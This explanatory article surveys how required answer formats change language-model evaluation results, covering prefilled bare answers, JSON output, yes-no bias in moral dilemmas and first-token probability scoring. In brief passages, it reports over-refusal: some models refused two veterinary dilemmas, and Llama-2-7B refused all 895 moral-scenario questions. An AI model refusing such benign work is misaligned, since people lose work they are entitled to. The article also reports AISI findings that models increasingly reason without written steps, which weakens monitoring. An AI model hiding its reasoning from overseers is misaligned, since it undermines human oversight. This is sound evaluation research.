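On open mathematics, prefilling lowered scores by 51 points compared with thinking off. The strict instruction lowered these four models' scores by only 12 points, mainly because two of them did not follow it. The 51-point loss is not directly comparable with the 15-point average given earlier, which included GPT-5.4. The prefill runs also used a different version of DeepSeek and fewer questions for the two smaller Qwen models.

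The prefill made the models answer first, but did not always make them stop there. On open mathematics, 99% of Qwen3-4B's replies went on to reason after the box. Only the first box counted, and 19% of Qwen3-4B's first answers were correct. Across all four models, 17% of the open-mathematics replies later gave another box with different contents, though some of these may only have rewritten the same answer. In one yes-or-no example, Qwen3-235B first answered "yes", a crab could stretch out fully on a king-sized mattress, then compared the sizes and corrected itself to "no", but only the "yes" counted towards its score.

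Some models broke the restriction in other ways. Qwen3-235B once wrote an entire calculation inside the box, ending in the answer. In almost a third of its replies, including nearly half of those to multiple-choice questions, DeepSeek left the first box empty or unclosed, or put something unreadable in it. All of these replies counted as wrong, so much of DeepSeek's loss on multiple choice may be due to formatting errors. Such errors cannot explain much of Qwen3-235B's loss on open mathematics, where 94% of the replies gave only the answer, as instructed, and 41% were correct.

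The position of the supplied words matters. When Lei and colleagues put the same opening at the end of the user's message instead, the models started a new reply and mostly behaved as they did with thinking off. Qwen3-32B wrote out its working on every GSM8K problem and scored 94%.

A prefill can also be used to try to make a model skip its reasoning. In *When Can Large Reasoning Models Save Thinking?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) started replies with a statement that the thinking was finished. The models sometimes skipped their reasoning and sometimes resumed it. Skipping it made the replies shorter but less accurate.

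### Models that need fewer written steps

How much a bare answer hurts a model's performance depends on how much the model can work out before it writes anything, and that is changing quickly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests new models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. One is models' need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems.

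AISI measured this with mathematics problems that models had to solve without written steps. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for the models AISI had tested earlier. Both times are estimates of the problems' difficulty, not of how long the models took.

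The newest models will therefore probably lose less than 25 points when they obey a strict instruction on school mathematics. The AISI figures do not show that the loss has disappeared, because they describe how hard a problem a model can solve, not how often it gets easier ones wrong. Harder questions may still need written steps. An evaluator can measure the remaining loss by giving the same model a sample of the questions twice, once with room for working and once without.

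This ability also makes a one-word reply harder to interpret. A correct answer to a long problem used to suggest that the model had written its reasoning somewhere or had seen the problem before. Now the model may have worked out the answer without writing any reasoning that an evaluator could check.

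## Whether the required form changes the answer

Models often get hard questions wrong when the required form leaves no room for written working. The form can also affect answers to questions that need no working and have many right answers. For example, "Oak" answers "Name a tree." equally well as a bare word or inside a data structure, but a model may name different trees in the two forms.

### The same word inside a data structure

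Software that uses a language model often requests replies in JSON, such as `{"word": "oak"}` for a tree, because other programs can read it easily. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, tested whether requesting JSON changes the word a model chooses.

The July 2026 test reused 31 requests and 44 models from an early round of the one-word survey. It replaced "Reply with one word only." with an instruction to answer in JSON and a template with a blank for the answer. Each model answered each request four times, and nothing forced it to use the format.

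Parikh scored the answers by surprisal, which is low when other models give the same answers, and compared JSON answers only with other JSON answers. Average surprisal fell from 1.80 bits to 1.58 with JSON, which makes a typical answer about 16% more likely. For "Pick a word.", the share of "serendipity" rose from 41% to 64%, and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36.

When asked for JSON, the models moved towards the answers that other models gave most often, but the number of different answers per reply hardly changed, from 0.42 to 0.39. This is evidence against the explanation that providers lower the temperature when they detect a request for JSON, because a lower temperature would make each model repeat itself much more.

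The most common answer stayed the same in 28 of the 31 categories. In the other three, the original top answer was only weakly favoured. The top insect changed from ant, with 43% of the answers, to butterfly, with 60%. The top board game changed from chess to Monopoly, and the top dance from salsa to tango. Less than 4% of the JSON answers were words that no model had given in plain text.

Asking for JSON sometimes changed an individual model's answer completely. Parikh found 144 cases where a model kept giving the same uncommon answer in plain text, and repeated each request 20 times in plain text and 20 times in JSON. The answers differed significantly between the two forms in 76 of those cases. When asked for a fruit in plain text, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Fable 5 always said "mango". In JSON, Terra always said "apple", while Fable still said "mango" in 19 of 20 runs. Fable's answer did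 change when it was asked for a color. It never said "cerulean" in plain text but always did in JSON.

The change varied widely around the average for all 44 models. Only six models' overall scores changed by more than chance would explain: DeepSeek v3.2, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All six became more conventional. DeepSeek's score fell furthest, from 2.63 bits to 1.32. Extreme scores tend to become less extreme when a test is repeated, but Parikh estimates that this would account for only 0.05 bits of DeepSeek's fall.

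Thirteen models scored higher in JSON, but not necessarily because they became more inventive. Llama 4 Maverick gained 0.56 bits, the largest increase, yet its most frequent answer changed in only 7 of the 31 categories. Its answers became more unusual mainly because the other models converged on different answers.

### Tool-use training or habits of text?

Parikh also tried four other forms. The table shows how each changed mean surprisal and how often models answered "serendipity" when asked to pick a word. In plain text, they did so 41% of the time.

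| Required form | Example | Change in surprisal | "Serendipity" |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | `{"word": "oak"}` | −0.22 bits | 64% |
| XML | `<word>oak</word>` | −0.23 bits | 59% |
| YAML | `word: oak` | −0.09 bits | 65% |
| CSV | "word" on one line, "oak" on the next | −0.09 bits | 52% |
| Square brackets | `[oak]` | +0.13 bits | 41% |

The surprisal figures include only models that used the required form in at least 90% of their replies. Without this rule, a model that failed to follow the format could appear to give more original answers. Granite produced valid CSV only about 1% of the time, and its malformed replies would have raised its score by 1.49 bits.

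The changes for YAML and CSV were too small to distinguish from chance. Parikh thinks the difference comes mainly from tool-use training, in which developers teach models to operate other software by writing structured commands, usually in JSON or XML. Models mostly read YAML and CSV and rarely have to answer in them. Square brackets are not a data format, and there is no good explanation yet for why they made answers more varied.

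Models may also learn the habit from ordinary text, where the value inside a data structure is often a standard example. The results for "Pick a word." support this, because all four data formats raised the share of "serendipity", and YAML raised it most. Parikh concludes that both causes probably contribute.

The evidence that tool-use training causes the effect is indirect, because it comes from comparing formats rather than from what any model was trained on. Parikh also used only one wording for each format. A better test would repeat the JSON requests on a model whose versions from every training stage are published. An effect that appeared only after tool-use training would support Parikh's explanation, but if JSON already narrowed the base model's answers, the more likely cause would be ordinary text in its training data.

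For questions with no wrong answer, asking for JSON in the prompt accounted for nearly all of the change in surprisal, and constrained decoding added very little. On the 36 models that supported constrained decoding, mean surprisal was 1.79 bits in plain text, 1.56 when the prompt asked for JSON and 1.53 when the software also enforced the format.

### The format tax

When a question has a right answer, a required format that changes the model's answer can lower its score. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) defines the format tax as performance in free text minus performance in the required format. This differs from the performance lost when a model gives only an answer, because the required format may include a field for reasoning.

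In an early study, *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that models reasoned less accurately in simple formats, with one field for reasoning and one for the answer, than in free text. Will Kurt replied the same year in *Say what you mean*, attributing the result to the prompts and the programs that extracted the answers.

Lee and colleagues tested ten models in April 2026, including six whose weights anyone can download. The reasoning tests covered competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles, and the formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. If a reply broke the format, the scoring program still searched the text for the answer, so most formatting mistakes did not count as wrong answers.

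The table shows each model's average accuracy in free text and how it changed with a format, in percentage points.

| Model | Type | Free text | Format requested | Requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Open | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Open | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Open | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Open | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Open | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
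| Nemotron 3 Nano | Open | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | Closed | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | Closed | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Closed | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 |

Across the open models, accuracy fell by an average of 4.2 points when the prompt only requested the format and 5.8 points when the software also enforced it, so about 70% of the loss appeared with the request alone. Lee and colleagues also found a significant effect in 39 of 72 combinations of open model, test and format. In 36 of those 39, the request alone was enough to produce it.

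Three of the four closed models lost nothing when the prompt only requested a format. Enforcement did serious damage to one of them, GPT-5.4-nano, but not in JSON. In XML, its mathematics score fell by 59 points. It often filled the answer field with a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." instead of doing the calculation. Lee and colleagues suspect that its training in structured output covered JSON and did not carry over to other formats. (Claude and Grok allowed enforcement only in JSON.)

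Some models did better with a required format because it prompted them to reason. When OLMo 3.1 32B answered in free text, it guessed on 16% of the logic puzzles without showing any working. It did this less often when the format included a reasoning field.

Shorter reasoning may also explain much of the drop in accuracy. In 71% of the comparisons, the formatted reply was shorter than the free one. Correct answers turned wrong most often when the format made a reply much shorter or much longer, and did so in over 40% of the most extreme cases. The pattern was almost the same whether or not the format was enforced.

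If models lose accuracy by reasoning and formatting at once, separating the two should help. Lee and colleagues let the open models answer freely, then asked them to put the answer into the format. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of the 72 combinations and reduced it in 2. Some of the improvement went beyond recovering the accuracy lost to formatting. On the science questions, OLMo 3.1 32B scored 8 points higher after reformatting than in its original free-text replies, so the second step must have done more than copy the answer.

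When the models used their reasoning mode for both formatted and free-text replies, the performance loss from requiring a format nearly disappeared on the reasoning tests. Compared with formatted replies without reasoning, formatted replies with reasoning were significantly better in 43 of the 72 combinations but worse in 11.

### Is it the format or something else?

A format instruction usually makes the prompt longer and asks for extra content, so a loss of accuracy might come from those changes rather than from the format itself. *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (Yuan, 2026) used causal inference to separate the effects of instructions and format on GPT-4o. Simple comparisons showed gains on some tasks, losses on others and no change on the rest, but the causal analysis found no effect of format in 43 of 48 cases. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model,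 was even less sensitive to format.

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, dealt with the problem by adding a control prompt. Fan asked models to state the problem, the known values, the approach and each step with a check, using JSON in the long JSON prompt and ordinary prose in the control prompt. The table shows accuracy on 100 difficult competition problems.

| Model | Short prompt, free text | Long prompt, prose | Long prompt, JSON |
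|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

The extra content lowered the two weaker models' scores by 8 to 9 points, and JSON lowered them by another 28 and 19. Confounding therefore explains less than half of the loss. On easier school problems, JSON changed no model's score by more than 4 points, which is closer to Yuan's result.

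Fan argues that a required format lowers a model's score when solving the problem leaves the model little capacity to handle the format as well. But Haiku and Sonnet scored almost the same in free text, so their ability to solve the problems does not explain why the format lowered only Haiku's score. Fan points instead to how concisely they reason. On the problems both solved, Sonnet typically used 94 tokens and Haiku 665.

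For Haiku, the main problem was the length limit. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, 49% of its JSON replies were cut off. When Fan raised the limit to 8,192, Haiku's score rose from 52.5% to 84.0%, leaving a gap of less than 5 points. This helps reconcile Fan's result with that of Lee and colleagues, who found that the required format did not lower the same model's score.

GPT-4o-mini never reached the limit, and raising it made almost no difference, but a simpler form improved its score. In a separate run, the model scored 59.0% in free text, 58.3% with a single reasoning field, 47.1% with structured steps and 36.3% with the full set of fields. For this model, JSON itself lowered the score very little, and most of the loss came from the elaborate form.

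Removing the reasoning field could be worse. GPT-4o scored 56.3% in free text and 58.7% in JSON with one reasoning field, but 17.0% when the JSON had only an answer field.

Fan also disputes the claim that the best closed models are immune. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96.2% on 133 competition problems in free text and 91.0% in JSON. The difference is seven problems, which could easily be chance. A stronger test would need harder problems, since these left almost no room for an effect to show.

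### The request or the constraint?

The finding that requesting a format reduces accuracy more than enforcing it does not hold for every model. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested three small open models on 200 school mathematics problems and found that enforcement reduced accuracy more.

| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
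| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

The conclusion depends heavily on Llama, which lost 25 points under enforcement. Qwen lost about one, and Verma treats the gpt-oss result as unreliable. The problems were also easier than those Lee and colleagues used, which may be why the required format didn't noticeably reduce Qwen3-8B's score here. Comparing the length of Llama's replies with and without enforcement could show whether the constraint cut its working short. If it did, this would be another case of missing steps.

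Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that a constraint cannot lower accuracy if everything else stays the same. Suppose a model has finished its reasoning and is about to write the answer. If Z is the share of probability on permitted tokens at a given step of the correct answer, rescaling gives

new probability of the correct answer = old probability ÷ (Z₁ × Z₂ × …)

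A constraint that forbids some tokens cannot lower the probability of an answer it allows, because at each token it divides that probability by the share on allowed tokens, which is at most 1. If the correct answer has a probability of 45%, and forbidden tokens have 10% of the probability at its first token and none after that, the constraint raises the answer's probability to 45% ÷ 0.9 = 50%.

The proof assumes that the reasoning stays the same and that the constraint permits the correct answer. It also counts a correct answer in the wrong format as wrong, so part of the advantage comes from the scoring rule. Nguyen and colleagues accept that constraining the reasoning itself can help or harm. The proof is therefore compatible with Llama's loss if the constraint changed how Llama reasoned.

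Their experiments on open models support the argument for the final answer. When the prompt and expected format were the same, models generally did at least as well with the format enforced as without. Models that had to fit all their reasoning into JSON often did worse than those that reasoned freely first, which agrees with Lee and colleagues.

A constraint can also supply part of the answer. One task was to join the last letters of four names, and the software allowed only four-letter answers. With this constraint, the smallest model's score rose from 60.7% to 66.1%. The constraint is useful in an application, but it prevents an evaluator from testing whether the model can count to four.

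### Saying no to both questions

Requiring a yes-or-no reply can determine a model's answer, even though the format is easy to follow. Cheung, Maier and Lieder reported in 2025 that language models often contradict themselves when a moral question is reversed. A model may say "no" when asked if it approves of an action and "no" again when asked if it opposes it. They found that this yes-no bias was far stronger in models than the effect of similar rewording in people.

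The contradiction may come from a bias toward the word "no", toward whichever option the prompt lists last, or toward rejecting whatever a question proposes, however the answer is expressed. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, designed an experiment to separate these effects.

Huang used twenty dilemmas, each a choice between following a moral rule and breaking it for the greater good. Ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families answered in 23 configurations, mostly different reasoning settings, over 1.35 million trials, each in a new conversation. The main analysis covers 18 dilemmas, because some models refused to answer the two about veterinary medicine.

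Suppose the question is whether to break a promise in order to save several lives. Huang asked models "Do you APPROVE" or "Do you OPPOSE" the action, followed by "Answer ONLY with yes or no." Other versions put "no" before "yes." These figures are invented to illustrate how a model might respond.

| Question | Printed order | "Yes" | "No" | Supports the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve? | yes, no | 30% | 70% | 30% |
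| Oppose? | yes, no | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Approve? | no, yes | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Oppose? | no, yes | 30% | 70% | 70% |

An evaluator who asked only the first question would conclude that the model is against breaking the promise, but asking only the second would lead to the opposite conclusion. Averaged over all four versions, the model's answers support the action 55% of the time, which is close to an even split.

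To measure the bias, subtract the support in the "oppose" version from the support in the "approve" version. A consistent model would score 0, and one that always said "no" would score −1. With "yes" printed first, the result is 0.30 − 0.80 = −0.50. With "no" first, it is 0.40 − 0.70 = −0.30. A preference for a word stays the same when the order changes, while a preference for a position reverses, so

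word effect = (−0.50 + −0.30) ÷ 2 = −0.40

position effect = (−0.50 − −0.30) ÷ 2 = −0.10

The model leans strongly towards "no" and slightly towards the option printed last. Together, the two effects add up to the original −0.50.

This still does not separate the word "no" from the act of rejecting the proposal, so Huang replaced the words with letters, such as "A" for yes and "B" for no. Varying the question and the meaning and order of the letters gives eight versions. A model that tends to choose whichever letter means yes, for both the "approve" and "oppose" questions, favours the affirmative verdict itself.

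The letters used to label options can affect a model's answer, so it is important to swap which option each letter stands for. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' moral judgments changed when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)".

### Three sources of bias

The models with the largest apparent bias had little or no preference for a verdict. The table shows three models with reasoning turned off. Negative numbers mean a preference for "no", the last option or the negative verdict.

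| Model | Apparent bias | Word | Position | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

A score of −0.91 means that Sonnet 4.5 said "yes" at most 9% of the time on average, whether the question was about approving or opposing. This preference for "no" disappeared when letters replaced the words, so it doesn't show that the model rejects everything. Luna's answers to the reversed yes-or-no questions were nearly consistent, but with letters it strongly favoured the affirmative verdict. A check that only reversed the question would have missed this bias and ranked Luna among the best models.

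However, Luna's result depends on how the question is reversed. When Huang replaced "approve" and "oppose" with full questions about the two possible actions, the verdict effect shrank to between 0.07 and 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. Luna may be responding to those two verbs, so its original result is weak evidence that Luna generally tends to affirm.

Both Gemini models tended to choose the first option, while the Claude models with a sizeable position effect tended to choose the last. Changing the option labels could reverse a model's tendency. All 23 configurations showed at least one effect that seemed larger than chance, but Huang tested several effects per configuration without correcting for multiple comparisons, so some of the smaller ones may be due to chance.

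Reasoning helped some models a great deal, reducing Sonnet 4.5's apparent bias by 0.70. In Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning almost eliminated the position effect, but the word effect remained. In Luna, more reasoning cut the verdict effect from 0.42 to 0.22, while the apparent bias stayed at about −0.08. A low reasoning setting often had no effect, because the models then wrote no reasoning on most questions.

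### When the bias matters most

A model with a clear opinion can give consistent answers even if the form pulls it in one direction. Huang estimated each model's opinion, θ, from 24 differently worded ratings of how acceptable the two actions were. It runs from −1 (firmly against the action) to +1 (firmly for it). The probability of supporting the action is then

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s))

where m is the strength of the pull and s is how gradually the model moves from one answer to the other as its opinion changes. The sign of m depends on which answer supports the action. As an illustration, take m and s both equal to 0.2.

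| Opinion (θ) | Support when the form favours it | Support when the form opposes it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 99% | 95% | 4 points |
| 0 | 73% | 27% | 46 points |

The pull is equally strong in both rows, but it has a large effect on the answer only when the model is undecided. A test of easy moral questions would therefore find little bias even in a susceptible model. Huang found that GPT-5.4-mini, with reasoning off, was close to undecided on 17 of 18 dilemmas and still showed almost no word effect, which is good evidence that it resists this bias. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three, so its small apparent bias is much weaker evidence of resistance.

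Evaluators can avoid the problem by letting the model under test state its decision in its own words and having a second model assign the reply a one-word label. Without a yes or no to choose, the models still took a clear side in 97.5% of about 23,000 replies. Two classifiers from different developers agreed on 99.3% of the replies both had scored, and never assigned the same reply to opposite sides. The classifications also correlated well with the opinions estimated from the ratings, typically at 0.87. Agreement between classifiers shows only that the replies were clear, but the correlation with the ratings suggests that free text also captures the model's opinion.

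## Reading the answer from probabilities instead of text

An evaluator can score a tuned model on a question with lettered options by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the letters, as with base models, instead of reading its reply. This avoids long replies and formatting errors, but it produces an answer even when the model would have written something else.

### First-token scoring

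First-token scoring takes as the answer whichever permitted option has the most probable first token. It has four steps.

1. The evaluator writes a prompt with the question and lettered options, ending where the answer should begin, for example with "Answer:".
2. The model runs once and gives a probability to every token that could come next.
3. The scoring program looks up the tokens for A, B, C and D, ignores all the others and picks the most probable letter.
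4. If the evaluator also wants a measure of confidence, the program divides each letter's probability by the total for all four. This step is renormalisation.

The next table gives invented probabilities for a question whose right answer is B.

| Next token | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | 0.5% |
| B | 60% | 0.3% |
| C | 6% | 0.1% |
| D | 6% | 0.1% |
| Sure | 0% | 90% |
| all other tokens | 20% | 9% |

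The base model gives the four letters 80% of its probability, including 60% for B, so the program picks B with a confidence of 60 ÷ 80, or 75%. The tuned model is about to write "Sure! The answer is B," so the four letters share only 1% of its probability. But A has half of that 1%, so the program picks A with a confidence of 50%.

Comparing the probabilities of the answer letters suits base models, whose written replies are often unusable. Using letters also avoids splitting probability among different wordings of the same answer. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) adds that there is no text to misread and that the scores do not depend on random sampling.

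Evaluators of base models still have to choose how to calculate the score. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, compared scoring methods on 26 small base models at different points in training. They looked for scores that rose steadily during training, were clearly above chance and ranked the models consistently. For small models, cloze scoring and the correct answer's probability without renormalisation worked best. Lettered options and plain accuracy became more competitive in larger models. Two reasonable combinations of settings ranked six Norwegian models in largely opposite orders.

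### What tuning changes

First-token scoring can fail with a tuned model in two ways, which *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) calls misalignment and misinterpretation. In misalignment, the most probable first token is not an option, as when the model starts with "I believe the answer is A" or a refusal. In misinterpretation, the token looks like an option but has another meaning. For example, "A possible answer could be C" starts with the article "A", which the program counts as option A.

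The first token of a tuned model's reply can also have little to do with the answer. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), the tuned version of Gemma4-31B gave its most likely opening token an average probability of 99.5% on school mathematics problems. When it had to start with one of the 19 next most likely tokens instead, it solved almost as many problems. The base version spread its probability more widely and did worse when it had to start with a less likely token.

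Researchers still use the method on tuned models. *UQMIA* (2026), a tutorial on uncertainty in medical imaging, scored twenty tuned models this way and treated the renormalised probability of the chosen letter as the model's confidence.

### When the score and the text disagree

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often first-token scoring gives a different answer from the written reply. They tested three sizes of Llama-2-Chat, two versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct and the larger Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct on 414 survey questions about public issues, with the options in ten orders. A classifier trained on hand-labelled replies identified which option each written reply contained, or marked the reply as a refusal.

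The mismatch rate reached 66.2% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model and fell with size, to 13.3% for the 70-billion-parameter model. Refusals caused much of the mismatch, but a considerable share had other causes.

The researchers tried four instructions. The first and loosest asked the model to select one option, the second to "only give a single letter", and the third and firmest to start the answer with a single letter. For five of the six models, the first-token choice and the written answer mismatched less often under the third instruction than under the first, but the mismatch did not disappear. The fourth instruction showed a sample question ending in "Answer: C", and for five models it produced more mismatch than the third. With this example, first-token scoring chose C for Llama-2-70B about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under the third instruction, while the written answers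 were spread more evenly. The example had changed the probability of the letter C much more than it changed the opinions the model stated in its written answers.

Wang and colleagues also tested the models on MMLU, where the answers are right or wrong, using the "single letter" instruction.

| Model | Mismatch | Accuracy, text | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
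| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama-2-13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama-2-70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |

First-token scoring gave every model a lower score, and the drop was largest for the two smaller Llama models. Most of the disagreement between the two methods doesn't show up in accuracy, though. For Mistral-7B v0.1, the methods gave different answers on 15.1% of questions, but the scores differ by less than a point. Both answers can be wrong, and questions that only one method gets right can offset those that only the other gets right. Similar scores are therefore poor evidence that the two methods produce the same answers.

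In a follow-up, *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested whether written answers are also more stable. They made small changes to MMLU questions, such as adding typos or reordering the options, and measured how much the answers varied. The table shows the results for reordering, in bits. A model that always chose the same answer would score 0, and one that split evenly between two answers would score 1.

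| Model | Mismatch | Variation, first token | Variation, text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2-13B | 35.3% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Llama-2-7B | 51.4% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-7B | 56.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |

Written answers were more stable wherever the mismatch was large. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* recommends probability scoring partly because it should be less sensitive to the order of the options, but it was more sensitive than written answers for three of these four tuned models. Part of the problem was that the program scored the first token of the reply, but Llama-2 started its replies with a space and Gemma usually started with "Answer:". Scoring a later token helped slightly, but the written answers were still more stable.

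In one MMLU subject, moral scenarios, Llama-2-7B refused to answer all 895 questions. First-token scoring still recorded an answer to each.

### The gap in newer models

The gap between the two methods varies widely between models, and written answers do not always score higher. Verma scored one model, recorded as Qwen3-14B, on 1,000 MMLU questions in four ways. It scored 77.2% when it wrote its answers, and 75.2% when it wrote them after five worked examples. Comparing the options' probabilities after a plain-text prompt with five examples gave 75.8%. But when the program read the letters' probabilities at the first position after the chat template, the score fell to 21.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Since the probabilities were informative after the plain-text prompt, the method failed because it read them at a point where the model was not about to answer. The gap between written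 answers and this kind of scoring was 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and only 1.6 for Mistral-7B.

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports large gaps between the two kinds of score on a cybersecurity test. Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% from probabilities and 85.9% from written answers, while Gemma-4 scored 86.6% from probabilities and 45.7% from written answers. Because the gaps run in opposite directions, no fixed correction could convert one kind of score into the other.

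### Starting the reply for the model

An answer stem can move the scored position to a point where the answer is likely to come next. Cappelletti and colleagues started each reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and then scored the next token as usual. The table shows how often a letter was the most probable of all tokens on MMLU, and the accuracy of first-token scoring.

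| Model | Letter most probable, no stem | Letter most probable, stem | Accuracy, no stem | Accuracy, stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5% | 99.3% | 63.1% | 68.4% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 85.9% | 97.0% | 68.9% | 69.1% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 27.6% | 61.9% | 65.1% | 66.0% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.7% | 41.2% | 76.4% | 79.7% |

The stem improved all four scores, raising Gemma-2-9B's from 33.9% to 72.1%. Telling the model in the prompt to answer only with one of the options was less reliable. The instruction worked almost as well for Gemma-2-9B but lowered Mistral-Nemo's score to 58.1%. On a test of moral decisions, Gemma-7B's accuracy fell from 77.5% to 64.3% with a stem. Like any prefill, a stem also prevents the model from writing out its reasoning before it answers.

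The scores without a stem are surprisingly good. Llama-3.1-8B would have started its answer with a letter on fewer than one question in ten, but the most probable letter was right 63.1% of the time. The probabilities can therefore point to the right answer even when the model would write something else.

### A forecast that answers another question

Conversely, a confident score can contain almost no information. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this in a forecasting task in *Scoring the Wrong Question*. A model reads a passage and writes a short note about it. A forecaster sees the note and a multiple-choice question about the passage, and predicts how many of 100 readers who see only the note would answer correctly, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90. One such reader then answers the question. In the main comparison, the same model plays all three parts.

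The forecasting prompt quotes the reader's question in full, including its closing instruction, "Answer with exactly one of: A, B, C, D." The request for a forecast comes after the quoted question. In one example, the correct answer according to the note is A. The table shows Qwen3-4B's probabilities for the next token.

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| A | almost 100% |
| 5, the first token of "50" | 5.27 in a trillion |
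| first tokens of the other four numbers | 0.09 in a trillion |

The model is answering the reader's question. The scoring program considers only the five numbers, which together have a probability of 5.36 in a trillion. Renormalising gives "50" a share of

5.27 ÷ 5.36 = 98.3%

An evaluator who saw only this figure would think the model was almost certain that 50 readers in 100 would succeed.

When Guo and colleagues let the model write freely, it replied "A" and then, on the next line, "50". The score happened to match the forecast here, which was unusual. Three Qwen3 models each gave most of the renormalised probability to "10" on 187 to 236 of 240 other passages. When the researchers used an answer stem to move the scored position to the forecast, the top number stayed the same for only 5% to 13% of passages.

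### Option mass

Renormalisation hides this failure, but the probabilities before renormalisation reveal it. Guo and colleagues measure it with the option mass, the total probability the model gives to the first tokens of all permitted options:

option mass = p(t₁) + p(t₂) + … + p(tₙ)

Here t₁ to tₙ are the options' distinct first tokens, so a token that several options share counts once. In the invented example at the start of this section, the option mass is 80% for the base model and 1% for the tuned one. In the forecasting example, it is 5.36 in a trillion. Calculating the option mass does not require knowing the right answers.

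Guo and colleagues treat a median option mass below 50% as a warning. They tested seven tuned models on 64 questions with the same note, first at the start of the reply and then after the stem "Out of 100 such readers, about".

| Model | Answer letter most probable, no stem | Median option mass, no stem | Median option mass, stem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 98% | under 0.00001% | over 99.9% |
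| Qwen3-8B | 95% | under 0.00001% | over 99.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 97% | under 0.00001% | over 99.9% |
| Phi-3-mini | 98% | 0.06% | 93% |
| Mistral-7B | 47% | 0.0003% | 99% |
| Falcon-7B | 0% | 0.01% | 53% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 72% | 39% | 89% |

Two further models, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-8B, also started below 50% and rose above 99% with the stem.

Low option mass can also be caused by the chat template. Falcon's template leaves out the space before the reply, so the most probable token was a space or a line break. Adding a space to the end of the prompt made the first token of a permitted number the most probable on 63 of the 64 questions. Mistral's template has the same fault.

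### The deletion test

To find out why the models answered the quoted question, Guo and colleagues deleted only its closing instruction. The share of questions on which an answer letter was most probable fell to 0% for the three Qwen3 models and to about 2% for SmolLM2 and Mistral. When they kept the instruction and deleted the list of choices instead, the three Qwen3 models and SmolLM2 still favoured a letter on 67% to 89% of questions. The quoted instruction therefore produced the letters for these models. Phi-3 still favoured a letter on half the questions without the instruction, and stopped only when they deleted the list of choices as well.

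In another test on Qwen3-4B, 60 of the notes were about an unrelated passage and contained no answer the model could copy. The model still favoured a letter on 58 of them, so the notes were not the main cause.

Explaining the task better can help, but adding one sentence was not enough. When Guo and colleagues added a sentence saying that the instruction to answer with a letter was for the readers, the median option mass stayed below 50% in all eight models tested. They also asked a language model to write two new prompts for the task without telling it about the problem. Both prompts stopped every model from starting with an answer letter, but with each prompt, three models still had low option mass for other reasons.

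### Does the repaired score predict anything?

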